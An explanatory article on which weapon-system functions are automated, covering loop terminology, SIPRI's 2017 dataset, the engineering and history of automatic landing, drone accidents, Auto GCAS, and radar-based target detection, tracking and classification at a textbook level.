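# Which Weapon-System Functions Can Be Automated, and Why Sensing and Targeting Are Delegated Differently

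## What a weapon system does, and what it means to delegate a function

A weapon system is a weapon together with whatever it needs to work: the vehicle that carries it, the sensors that find targets, the computer that calculates when and where to fire, and the radio links between them. NATO's definition also includes the personnel. Most of the system's tasks come before or after firing. It has to reach the right place, search the area, work out what is there and, if it is an aircraft, return to base. Machines have taken over these tasks at different times and to different degrees. Few people today object to an aircraft that lands itself, but diplomats in Geneva have for more than a decade been discussing machines that would choose what to attack. Their talks take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate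 effects.

To delegate a function means to hand it to a machine so that no person performs it at the time, though people still write the software, choose the settings and order the launch. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) describe an autonomous weapon as executing decisions that people made earlier and in general form, for instance about a type of target, and applying them to particular objects during the attack. Lundgren and Wood (2026) go further in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* and hold that machines never make decisions in any legally or morally relevant sense, but only execute processes. Philosophers may dispute this, but it suggests that it is useful to ask what process runs without a person and what a person had already settled before it began.

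### One mission from take-off to landing

Suppose a commander sends an uncrewed aircraft with two guided missiles to find a mobile rocket launcher in a valley. In the targeting cycle that Blanchard and Bruun condense from published military doctrines, before the flight, people set the goals of the campaign, then draw up lists of targets and choose the means of attack. The flight belongs to the next phase, mission execution, and in the final phase people assess the result. The decision to use force can originate in any phase before the last.

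The aircraft takes off and *navigates*, working out its own position and following a route to the valley. There it *searches* the ground with a camera and a radar. It *detects* a patch warmer than the hillside, which establishes only that something is there. As the patch moves, the system *tracks* it by updating its position from one image to the next, so that the thing now behind the barn counts as the same thing that was on the road a minute ago. The system *classifies* the object by assigning it to a type, first as a vehicle, then as a heavy truck, then as a truck with launch tubes. It *identifies* the truck by determining whose it is, or which particular truck it is, since both armies may own the same model.

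Someone or something then has to *select* the target, that is, determine whether the aircraft will attack this particular object. If so, the aircraft *engages* by applying force, in this case by releasing a missile. The camera stays on the spot while the crew or software *assesses* the damage and whether a second missile is needed. The aircraft then navigates home and lands.

The functions up to identification describe the world, and selection adds a decision about what to do. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, has three rules that bear on this decision. Distinction requires attackers to distinguish combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military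 advantage that the attacker anticipates. Precautions require those who plan and carry out an attack to do what is feasible to spare civilians, including giving warnings where circumstances permit. Knowing an object's type is not enough to apply all three rules. If a launcher is parked beside a clinic, for example, identifying it as a launcher does not determine whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive.

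The terms are less settled than the list suggests. Heather Roff, a researcher at Arizona State University and Oxford, complained in a Future of Life Institute article that the American definition of an autonomous weapon leaves "select" unclear, since it might mean no more than "detect". The International Committee of the Red Cross has used "select" to include searching, detecting, identifying and tracking. Under that usage, most of what the aircraft's camera does counts as selection, and the line between sensing and targeting falls much earlier in the process.

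American military planners compress the same sequence into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Lundgren and Wood use this chain to argue for judging autonomy function by function, and they give a good reason to consider the order of the steps. They regard it as much less fraught for software to track the launcher after a person has found it than for a person to track it after software has found it, because the machine is then following a human judgement instead of a person following the machine's.

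### Automated and autonomous

An automated function follows fixed rules to a foreseeable result, while an autonomous function chooses among actions according to what its sensors register. An aircraft that flies through a list of coordinates typed in by an operator is automated, and one that works out its own route around a storm is closer to autonomous. Landing is clearly an automated function. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), suggest calling it "automatic" landing because the software follows very strict predefined rules.

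Specialists disagree on what separates autonomous systems from automated ones. Some consider an autonomous system just a more complex automated one, while others require a difference in kind. Andrew Williams, whose definition Boulanin and Verbruggen quote, reserves "autonomous" for a system that can understand higher-level intent and whose individual actions may be unpredictable even when its overall activity is not. Few if any machines in 2017 would have met that standard. Lundgren and Wood cite the Red Cross's finding that there is no clear technical distinction and recommend a sliding scale. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, also treat autonomy as a spectrum and note that there is no accepted benchmark for classing a weapon as fully autonomous.

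The disagreement matters less than one might expect, because a system's sophistication is a poor guide to whether people object to it. A landmine has one simple rule, to detonate if the weight on it falls between two values, yet once someone has laid it, it attacks without any further human act. The target recognition software that Boulanin and Verbruggen examined was not much more sophisticated. It compared sensor data with stored signatures and registered a match or no match, which they judged closer to basic automation than to autonomy. A route planner that weighs fuel, weather and terrain may well be more sophisticated, but hardly anyone wants a treaty about it. The objection to machine targeting therefore has to rest on the function and the absence of a person rather than on the machine's sophistication.

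### In, on and out of the loop

Another set of terms describes the person's role. A person is *in the loop* if the machine cannot complete the task without human input, and *on the loop* if the machine proceeds by itself while the person watches and can step in. If nobody can intervene, people are *out of the loop*. The campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch applied these terms to weapons in 2012, and they are still in use.

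Over the valley, with a person in the loop, the software might draw a box around the launcher and wait for a crew member to order the release. With a person on the loop, the missile would leave in ten seconds unless someone cancelled. With the person out of the loop, because the enemy has jammed the radio link, the aircraft would attack whatever matched its stored description of a launcher. The ten seconds is an invented figure, but the length of the delay greatly affects how much a supervisor can check. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that crews generally supervise defensive weapons with an autonomous mode, and use that mode only when an attack would come too fast for people to respond. Such a supervisor can switch the mode off, or override it between attacks, but can hardly review each shot.

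The terms apply to one function at a time. The same crew member can be in the loop for weapon release, which they must order, on the loop for the route, which they check occasionally, and out of the loop for steadying the wings against the wind, which is automatic. The arrangement can also change during a mission, which engineers call sliding autonomy. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot air defence system, whose operator engages the target that the system has detected and selected in manual mode, while the system engages by itself in "auto-fire" mode. The hardware is the same in both modes, so whether Patriot counts as an autonomous weapon at a given time depends on its setting and its crew's orders.

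### Four stages inside a function

The loop vocabulary describes the person's position but treats the task as a single unit. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. The model is intended to help designers decide which of a system's functions to automate and how far. They can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. For the decision stage, the model has a scale of ten levels. At the lowest level, the computer offers no help. Around the middle, it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and one level higher it gives the person a limited time to veto the action. At the highest level, it acts and ignores the person. In, on and out of the loop are rough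 divisions of this scale.

The stages show how two things the aircraft does on the same flight differ. The right-hand column below shows one of many possible arrangements.

| Stage | Landing | Attacking the launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Instruments measure height, speed and position | Camera and radar sweep the valley under software control |
| Analysing it | Software computes how far the aircraft is off its glide path | Software marks possible launchers and an analyst checks them |
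| Selecting a decision | Software picks the correction | A crew member determines whether to attack |
| Carrying it out | Motors move the control surfaces | The crew member orders the release and the missile steers itself |

Machines perform every function in the landing column and many in the attack column, where a person alone performs the function in one row. If software both determined whether to attack and ordered the release, the aircraft would become an autonomous weapon by most definitions, even with the same engines, camera and missile. If a person then steered the camera by hand while software still determined what to attack, the aircraft as a whole would be less automated, but the disputed function would not change. An overall score for how autonomous the aircraft is would therefore not rank these cases usefully.

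This is why Boulanin and Verbruggen call it "imprecise, if not meaningless" to treat autonomy as a general attribute of a system. They argue that some functions, such as navigation, can become autonomous without significant ethical, legal or strategic risk, while others, such as targeting, raise greater concern. An advisory board to the US Department of Defense had made the same point in 2012, writing that there are no fully autonomous weapon systems, just as there are no fully autonomous sailors.

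The whole-weapon label is still useful, because a treaty or procurement rule has to apply to some object, and "weapons that can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time" describes one well enough to start with. Lundgren and Wood keep a base definition of roughly that form for the most fundamental rules, but require anyone with a narrower question to specify which functions are autonomous and to what level. Problems arise when people leave out these details. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, says that writers routinely conflate "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous" weapons, and warns that the confusion can lead to dangerous oversights when forces deploy them.

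When applied to weapons, the four-stage model has a weak spot at the border between analysing and deciding. Suppose the commander has ruled before take-off that any launcher in the valley is a target. Once software labels an object "launcher", it has also selected the target, and nothing remains to decide. Software can also limit a choice that a person does make. A crew member who chooses among three vehicles marked by software may never look at a fourth that it left unmarked. Parasuraman and colleagues made a similar point about automation in general, writing that it does not merely supplant human activity but changes it.

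### SIPRI's count of 2017

Boulanin and Verbruggen built a dataset to find out how far armed forces had gone in automating each function. As of April 2017 it held 381 military systems from twelve countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Israel. Of these, 175 carried weapons, 195 did not, and the status of 11 was unclear. Developers had finished work on 225 of the 381 and were still working on 131. The researchers relied on open sources such as defence publications, company websites and YouTube videos. They looked for at least three independent sources on each system, but could not verify the details for many of them.

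Mobility was by far the most commonly automated function. Of the 336 systems that could move, 277 (about 82 per cent) had some ability to direct their own motion. This figure somewhat overstates their autonomy, because most of the systems with "autonomous navigation" followed coordinates that an operator had entered, and crews mostly used such functions alongside remote control.

The dataset included 154 systems with some autonomy in targeting. In 50 of them, the software was a decision aid that might detect, track and even prioritise targets, but a person decided whether to engage. Another 31 also used it as an aid, but the researchers could not tell whether these systems could also engage targets on their own. A further 24 were surveillance systems that passed target information to others, and all but one of these were known to be unarmed. The remaining 49, or 13 per cent of the whole dataset,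 could engage targets without a person's direct involvement. Most of these protected ships, ground installations or vehicles against incoming projectiles. A footnote attached to the 49 says that open sources did not reveal whether the recognition software was coupled to automatic fire control. The footnote would fit the 31 better and may be misplaced, but as printed it makes the figure of 49 less certain.

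These percentages describe the dataset, not the world's arsenals. The researchers concentrated on uncrewed and robotic systems and looked for autonomous functions, so conventional tanks and piloted fighters were unlikely to be included. The comparison between functions is more reliable because it is made within one sample. In 2017, that sample contained many machines that could move by themselves and fewer, mostly defensive, that could attack by themselves.

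The counts are a historical baseline that predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the war in Gaza, the two conflicts that Blanchard and Bruun single out for reported uses of AI in targeting decisions. Stop Killer Robots' *Research and monitoring* describes newer monitoring by Automated Decision Research, a team that the campaign created in 2021. The team follows existing and announced weapons with features relevant to autonomy.

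SIPRI also left out guided munitions, including cruise missiles, torpedoes and sensor-fused munitions (which use their own sensors to find a target after release), because mapping them would have required a separate study. This is a large omission. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), expressly covers guided munitions "capable of automated target selection", so a count based on the directive's scope would have to add such munitions to SIPRI's 49.

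## Navigation, flight control and landing

Developers had automated movement more often than any other function in SIPRI's sample, and flight has the longest record of automation of any kind of movement. Boulanin and Verbruggen name two conditions that help explain this. Developers must be able to state the task as a solvable mathematical problem and to map or model the surroundings in advance. Landing meets both conditions about as well as any military task, because the runway is fixed and surveyed and engineers can define the correct path down to it years before a particular aircraft arrives.

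### Measuring an error and correcting it

Automatic flight depends on feedback control, in which the system repeatedly measures how far the aircraft is from where it should be and corrects the deviation. On approach to a large airport, the measurement usually comes from two radio beams. One marks the runway's centreline and the other marks the slope down to it, normally 3 degrees. A receiver on board measures the aircraft's angular deviation from each.

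At 2 km from touchdown, the 3-degree slope is about 105 metres above the runway. An aircraft 0.1 degree above the slope is 2,000 × tan 0.1°, or about 3.5 metres, too high. The autopilot lowers the nose slightly and measures again. A real autopilot does this many times a second, but suppose for simplicity that it measures once a second and each time removes a fraction *k* of the error it finds. After *n* seconds the remaining error is

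*e*ₙ = (1 − *k*)ⁿ × 3.5 metres.

With *k* = 0.2, the error falls to 2.8 metres after one second and to less than 0.4 metres after ten. In those ten seconds, an airliner flying at 70 metres per second covers 700 metres, leaving 1.3 km to go. If a gust lifts the aircraft by two metres, the autopilot can correct for it without information about the gust, because the next measurement includes the gust's effect.

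Corrections can be too strong. At *k* = 2, this imaginary aircraft would keep swinging between 3.5 metres too high and 3.5 metres too low, and above 2 the swings would grow. Real aircraft take time to respond, so these problems start at much lower values of *k*. The strength of the correction also has to change with distance if the error is measured as an angle. An error of 3.5 metres is 0.1 degree at 2 km but 0.2 degree at 1 km, so an autopilot that responded to the angle alone would react twice as hard to the same error at 1 km. Designers therefore reduce its response as the runway gets closer.

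The beam cannot guide the aircraft all the way down, since following it to the ground would mean hitting the runway at nearly 4 metres per second. For the last few seconds a different loop takes over. A radio altimeter times the echo of a radio signal from the ground to measure height *h*, and the autopilot makes the rate of descent proportional to that height:

d*h*/d*t* = −*h*/*τ*.

If *τ* is 4 seconds, the aircraft sinks at 3.75 metres per second when it is 15 metres up and at 1 metre per second when it is 4 metres up. If the aircraft followed this rule exactly, its wheels would never touch the runway, because its rate of descent would approach zero along with its height. Designers solve this by aiming at an imaginary level slightly below the runway.

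People delegate less in an automatic landing than the word "landing" suggests. They choose the runway and define the path beforehand, and the machine makes corrections to stay on it. Instruments measure its distance from that path in metres throughout the landing, but no instrument gives a comparable measure of error for a decision to attack.

### From Sperry's gyroscope to the carrier deck

The first autopilots only kept an aircraft level. They relied on the gyroscope, a fast-spinning wheel in a free-moving mount, which keeps its orientation while the aircraft tilts around it. The angle between the wheel and the airframe is the error to correct. The American inventor Elmer Sperry connected gyroscopes to an aircraft's control surfaces, and his son Lawrence demonstrated the device in a flying boat over the Seine near Paris on 18 June 1914. Lawrence raised both hands from the controls while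 his mechanic, Emil Cachin, climbed out onto the wing, and the aircraft stayed level. Within a few years the Sperrys were testing pilotless aircraft meant to carry explosives, forerunners of the cruise missile.

Landing took longer to automate because it requires precise measurement of position as well as tilt. Bad weather gave engineers a strong reason to attempt it. In 1925 the US Post Office, which then flew its own mail planes, found that weather caused 76 per cent of its forced landings. On 23 August 1937 two US Army captains, Carl Crane and George Holloman, and the engineer Raymond Stout sat in a Fokker transport in Ohio while it homed on a series of ground radio beacons, descended and landed by itself. Many historians count this as the first fully automatic landing. Others say the first was by a Boeing 247 that the British test pilot Frank Griffiths flew in January 1945.

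British bombers returning from night raids sometimes found all their home airfields covered in fog. After the war, the British government gave the problem to the Blind Landing Experimental Unit, which worked on it into the 1960s. The radio beams of the time were not accurate enough near the ground, so the unit experimented with magnetic cables laid along the runway for direction and used a radio altimeter for height. On 10 June 1965, a British European Airways Trident arriving at Heathrow from Paris made the first automatic touchdown with fare-paying passengers on board.

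Airline crews still supervise automatic landings and mostly save them for poor visibility, including fog too thick for a pilot to land in. Wind can rule them out even when a pilot could land manually. On a Boeing 747-400, for example, crews may not use automatic landing in a headwind or crosswind of more than 25 knots.

An automatic landing system for an aircraft carrier must account for a moving runway. The US Navy put part of the feedback loop on the ship. A radar on the carrier tracked the approaching aircraft, a computer compared the aircraft's track with the correct path and allowed for the movement of the deck, and a radio link carried the corrections to the autopilot. A Douglas Skyknight landed this way on USS *Antietam* on 12 August 1957, with a pilot on board who did not have to steer.

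On 10 July 2013 the X-47B, an unarmed experimental jet with no cockpit, landed twice on USS *George H.W. Bush* off Virginia. It used satellite navigation to measure its position relative to the ship. On a third approach, the aircraft detected a fault in one of its navigation computers and flew to an airfield on shore instead. Aircraft had been landing automatically on carriers since 1957, but the X-47B was the first to do so without a pilot on board who could take over.

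Small civil aircraft have since acquired a version of the same function for emergencies. AIN (2026) reported the first activation in service of Garmin's Autoland, on 20 December 2025, after a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado. The system engaged automatically when the cabin air became too thin, then landed the aircraft at an airport near Denver. The two pilots, who were wearing oxygen masks and remained conscious, could have taken over but decided to leave it engaged.

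### Three channels and one accident in ten million

An automatic landing system has to keep working after a component fails, because a few metres above the runway in fog there may be no time for a pilot to take over. Designers usually achieve this through redundancy. For example, an autopilot may have three channels, each with its own sensors, computer and power supply. The system continually compares their outputs. If one channel disagrees with the other two, the system disconnects it and completes the landing with the remaining pair. With only two channels, a disagreement would reveal a fault without showing which channel had it.

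This arrangement breaks down if two or more channels fail during the same landing. If *p* is the chance that any one of them fails, and the failures are independent, the chance of this is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ ≈ 3 × (1/10,000)² = 3 in 100 million.

The factor of 3 is there because three different pairs can fail.

Britain's Air Registration Board, which certified the Trident, wanted automatic landing to cause no more than one fatal accident in ten million landings. If every failure were fatal, a single channel would cause a thousand times as many accidents as this target allowed, while three channels would cause about a third of the number allowed. Modern rules for large airliners are stricter in some respects. American and European regulators require that no single failure be able to destroy the aircraft, and that any combination of failures that would destroy it be "extremely improbable",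 which their guidance interprets as about one in a billion per flight hour. American guidance on automatic landing also limits the chance of touching down less than 60 metres past the start of the runway to one in a million.

The calculation depends heavily on the channels failing independently. Suppose that one in every hundred channel failures has a cause that disables all three at once, such as a programming error in shared software or water in a common duct. That alone would cause a total failure once in a million landings, more than thirty times the rate for independent failures and ten times the rate allowed by the British target. A fourth identical channel would not help with the programming error, because it would run the same software. Engineers therefore put much of their effort into making the channels different and keeping them physically apart.

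Military drones have often had less protection against failures than crewed aircraft. In *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Williams (2004) noted that cost savings mattered more for drones than for crewed aircraft and tended to reduce redundancy and component reliability. The crew could not always step in quickly either. On the Predator, a drone that its pilot flew with a joystick from a ground station, the controls had no effect while the autopilot was on. To switch it off, the pilot had to go through four menus, which took about seven seconds on average.

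### Landing drones by hand and by machine

Williams's accident records also allow a comparison between drones that people landed by hand and one that landed automatically. The US Army's Hunter and the Navy's Pioneer had an "external pilot", who stood beside the runway with a controller much like a hobbyist's and landed the aircraft by eye. This is difficult because, when the aircraft flies towards the pilot, left and right on the controller are the reverse of what the pilot sees. The Army's smaller Shadow took off from a launcher and landed automatically, usually without intervention from its crew.

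| Aircraft | Method of landing | Accidents on record | Accidents involving the pilot's landing errors or failure of the landing system | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter | External pilot | 32 | 7 | 22% |
| Pioneer | External pilot | 239 | 46 | 19% |
| Shadow | Automatic | 24 | 6 | 25% |

The Shadow's automatic system figured in about the same share of accidents as the human pilots of the other two aircraft. This doesn't show whether automation made a difference, because Williams counted accidents but did not report how many landings each aircraft had made. If the Hunter and the Shadow had each landed 10,000 times, their failure rates would be nearly equal. If the Shadow had landed only 2,000 times to the Hunter's 10,000, its automatic system would have been about four times as likely to fail on a given landing as the Hunter's pilot. The aircraft also differed in size, cost and age,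 and many of the accident records were only one sentence long. A proper test would compare crashes per landing for similar aircraft in similar weather.

The records do show a change in the kind of accident. Human factors, a category that includes poor displays and procedures as well as pilots' mistakes, played a part in 47 per cent of the Hunter's accidents and 21 per cent of the Shadow's. Because the Shadow had no external pilots, it avoided their landing errors, but its automation created opportunities for new mistakes. In one case, a Shadow crashed after its landing system failed. The crew sent a command to stop its engine, but the damaged aircraft could not receive it. When the same ground station then took control of a second Shadow on its approach, it sent the pending command to that aircraft, which also crashed.

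Williams's *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents* (2006) identifies flight-control automation, reversed controls and handovers between control stations as sources of accidents. On 6 April 2026 the US Air Force lost a YFQ-42A, a prototype uncrewed fighter, shortly after take-off. The manufacturer, General Atomics, attributed the loss to the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity (*YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing*, 2026). The company's president, David Alexander, told Aviation Week that the autopilot was a new high-performance design (*General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*). An autopilot needs both quantities to make corrections of the right size, because the same movement of a control surface turns a heavy aircraft less sharply than a light one, and a shift in the centre of gravity can make the aircraft much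 harder to keep stable.

### Taking control from the pilot

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter jet without the pilot's request, whereas in the cases so far a pilot or operator has handed control to the machine. Lockheed Martin developed it with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory, and the US Air Force began using it on the F-16 in 2014. It is meant to prevent crashes in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground, often after losing consciousness in a hard turn or losing track of which way is up. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

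The system continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If it calculates that a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, at the last moment when the manoeuvre will still work. That moment can come well above the ground. At 600 miles per hour in a 30-degree dive, a jet loses roughly 240 metres of height during the pull-up, not counting the height it loses while rolling upright. Once the aircraft is on a safe path, the system returns control to the pilot. The pilot can also override the system, but only while conscious.

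The system deliberately waits this long because one that pulled up whenever a pilot flew low would interfere with ordinary training and combat, and pilots would want to turn it off. Air Combat Command, the part of the US Air Force responsible for its fighters, specifies that the system should activate only when a ground collision would otherwise follow. Many pilots still disliked the idea. In *Software Saves Lives* (Cremedas, 2022), Mark Ruddell, an engineer at the Air Force Safety Center, said he had watched their attitude change over 18 years. Pilots who had once objected to a computer flying their aircraft now asked him when they would get the system.

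NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), a Russian-language report that Israel will fit the system to its own F-16s, gives the most recent count of lives saved. It reports that Tal Galaor, head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, said in December 2026 that the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, while the Air Force Safety Center had already counted 15 people by November 2022.

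Most of the difference comes from three incidents involving the F-22, a stealth fighter. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* explains that the Safety Center counts all three as saves, while Lockheed Martin counts only one. The incident both count happened over Alaska in June 2020. A disoriented pilot had rolled the aircraft past vertical, to 135 degrees, and was descending at about 600 miles per hour when the software took over. It completed the recovery about 2,600 feet above the ground. In a 2016 incident over the Gulf of Mexico, the software only sounded a warning, and the pilot recovered the aircraft by hand. The Safety Center judged that without the warning the pilot would probably have broken the minimum altitude or hit the water. That may well be right, but judging what would have happened is harder with the F-22 because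 its version of the system uses a fixed minimum altitude set by the pilot and leaves investigators less data than the F-16's.

The Safety Center's three F-22 pilots and Galaor's 13 add up to 16, though the two figures were counted differently. All these figures come from organisations that built or promoted the system. The laboratory's claim that it can prevent 98 per cent of such F-16 deaths is better read as a developer's estimate than as a measured result. But footage and flight data from some of the incidents leave little doubt that the system has saved lives. Other forces want it, and the US Navy plans to fit it to its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

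The pilots' change of mind matters more to the wider question of delegation than the exact count. Trained officers ask for a military machine that overrules them, sometimes with no chance of a veto, so people do not object to machine authority as such. It probably helps that the pilot and the designers want the same thing, that hitting the ground is never the right answer, and that a needless pull-up usually does no more than interrupt a manoeuvre.

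### Lost signals, false readings and rough ground

Feedback can correct only the errors that the sensors measure. Satellite navigation is vulnerable because its signals are so faint at the ground that a small transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing). Finnair suspended its flights to Tartu in Estonia for a month in 2024 because someone was disrupting the satellite signals that the approach there relied on. AFRL describes Auto GCAS as also relying on GPS, the American satellite system, and on a digital map of the terrain. If the GPS position were false, the software would check the aircraft's path against the wrong terrain.

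The traditional backup is inertial navigation, in which the aircraft works out its position by adding up its own measured accelerations and turns. Nobody can jam this, but small errors accumulate. A constant error of *b* in measured acceleration produces a position error of about ½*bt*² after time *t*. If *b* is 0.001 metres per second squared, roughly one ten-thousandth of gravity, the aircraft is 1.8 metres off after a minute and 180 metres off after ten. This may be good enough for crossing a sea but is too inaccurate for finding a runway. Meanwhile, the autopilot follows the wrong path precisely, with no sign of an error. Designers limit the drift by having the aircraft check its estimate against something outside it, such as the stars, a radio beacon or the shape of the ground below.

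A false sensor reading can do more damage than a missing one. On 4 November 2000, the US Navy's Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, was hovering at 500 feet. According to Williams, ground handling had damaged its antennas, so its radar altimeter gave a height of 2 feet. When the operators commanded it to land, the helicopter descended 2 feet, to 498. Its control system then registered a landing and shut down the engine, as designed.

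Airliners have crashed for a similar reason, despite the rules on redundancy. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was much too high, so an automatic function repeatedly pushed it down while the pilots tried to raise it. A second sensor of the same kind was reading correctly, but Boeing had designed the function to use only one at a time. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a false reading triggered the same function, killing another 157 people.

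Automatic control also carries out wrong instructions. The Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, follows a route that planners program in advance, including its movements on the ground. Williams reports that after one landing, the crew told it to taxi without knowing that a software fault in the planning system had set the taxi speed to 155 knots. The aircraft accelerated, failed to make a turn and ran off the runway. Reliable automation can also make people less able to catch such faults. *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents* (Walsh, 2026) reports a warning from an American safety committee for private and business flying that over-reliance on autopilots and declining manual flying skills can contribute to fatal crashes into terrain.

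Automatic movement is harder on the ground than in the air. An aircraft at 3,000 metres has few obstacles around it, and a stored map shows nearly all the terrain it could hit. An army vehicle crossing a field meets ditches, mud, fallen trees and people, few of which are on any map. In March 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered a million dollars for a driverless vehicle that could complete a desert course of about 140 miles. The best entrant covered a little over seven miles. Five vehicles finished a similar course the following year, and driverless taxis now carry passengers on city streets, but those streets have lanes, kerbs and detailed maps. In a field, feedback can still handle the steering, but choosing the path is harder because a laser rangefinder may get much the same return from a rock as from tall grass that the vehicle could drive through.

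## Sensing: detecting, tracking and classifying objects

All sensing shares the difficulty of telling a rock from tall grass. Software that looks for vehicles has to infer what kind of object produced a pattern of light, heat, sound or radio echoes. An autopilot's next measurement reveals an error in the flight path, but software that has misidentified a truck may make the same mistake with the next image.

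### From an echo to a named vehicle

Suppose cloud hides the valley from the aircraft's camera, so the search for the rocket launcher depends on radar. A synthetic aperture radar combines the echoes it receives along a stretch of the flight path to produce an image as sharp as one from a much larger antenna. Surfaces that reflect more radio energy back to the radar appear brighter, so metal vehicles usually stand out from grass. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the classic design of recognition software for such images to a 1993 proposal from Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre at MIT. The software discards areas that obviously hold no target, removes false candidates such as trees, and assigns a type to whatever remains.

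To *detect* an object, the software compares the brightness of each patch of the image with a threshold *T*. In a common textbook model, brightness varies randomly around an average *m* for empty ground and around *R* times *m* for a vehicle. Empty ground then exceeds the threshold with probability exp(−*T*/*m*), and a vehicle exceeds it with probability exp(−*T*/*Rm*). It follows that

chance of detection = (chance of false detection)^(1/*R*).

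The table applies this to a vehicle 20 times as bright as the ground, in an image with a million patches.

| Chance that an empty patch exceeds the threshold | False detections in the image | Chance of detecting the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 79% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 50% |

A better sensor or a more reflective target helps. If the vehicle were 100 times as bright as the ground, it would exceed even the strictest of these thresholds 87 per cent of the time. But for a given sensor and target, designers can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

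The ground's average brightness also changes from field to forest. Constant-false-alarm-rate detectors, which Zhou and colleagues count among the foundational methods, estimate this brightness from the patches around the one under test and adjust the threshold to match. They can miss vehicles standing in a row, because the neighbouring vehicles raise the brightness estimate and therefore the threshold.

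*Tracking* links detections of the same object over time. If a truck is moving along a road at 15 metres per second and the radar produces an image every two seconds, the software predicts that the truck will be 30 metres further on in the next image and looks for a detection near that point. If it finds one at 34 metres, it might place the truck at 32 metres, halfway between the prediction and the detection, and raise its estimate of the speed a little. Matching detections to vehicles is harder. A truck that disappears behind a barn for ten seconds may have driven 150 metres or stopped, and if another truck comes out, the software may attach the first truck's track to it.

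Such a swap matters because a label applied to an object stays with its track. If an analyst recognised the launcher at noon, the track may be the only reason to believe that the vehicle in view at ten past twelve is the same one. After a swap, the wrong truck carries the launcher's label, even though the analyst identified the launcher correctly.

To *classify* the vehicle, software compares it with the types it has on record. The sensor partly determines how specific these types can be. In a radar image that divides the ground into 30-centimetre patches, a nine-metre truck is about 30 patches long, which may be enough to distinguish a launcher from a fuel tanker but not to read a number plate.

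*Identification* usually needs evidence beyond the object's shape. Military aircraft carry transponders that answer coded radio challenges. A correct answer is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but airliners and friendly aircraft with broken transponders would not answer, so silence is only weak evidence of an enemy. For the truck in the valley, the evidence might be a painted marking, radio traffic or a track that began at a known enemy depot. The evidence needed does not depend on how much of this work the word "identify" covers in a treaty, which diplomats disagree about.

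### Stored signatures and learned classifiers

Engineers developed automatic target recognition in the 1970s as a form of pattern matching. Boulanin and Verbruggen list example patterns such as shape and height for tanks, speed or radio emissions for missiles, and sound for submarines. For a radar image, the software scores how closely the bright patch resembles each stored signature and reports a match only if the best score exceeds a set minimum.

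A single vehicle has many signatures. Zhou and colleagues note that even small changes in viewing angle can alter which parts of a target reflect most strongly. A library with one signature for every 5 degrees around the vehicle, at three heights, would need 216 signatures per type, and more to cover changes such as a turned turret or fuel drums strapped to the back. From the 1990s, engineers therefore relied more on features they expected to be stable, such as texture or the arrangement of the brightest reflections, and used statistical methods to weigh them.

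Learned classifiers, which became dominant in research during the 2010s, do not use hand-picked features. Developers give a neural network thousands of labelled images, and a training procedure repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. The resulting classifier handles variation much better, provided the training images include it. But the network may rely on anything in the images that separates the labels, even if it is not part of the vehicle. Many classifiers also divide their scores among only the types they were trained on, so they label an unfamiliar vehicle as one of those types unless the designers have added a way to reject it.

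In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen called the recognition abilities of existing weapons "rather rudimentary". Most could recognise only large, well-defined military objects. Robotic sentry guns could recognise a human being but not distinguish a soldier from a civilian. Learned classifiers for targeting were still experimental, partly because their behaviour was hard to predict and partly because developers lacked training images, many of which were secret.

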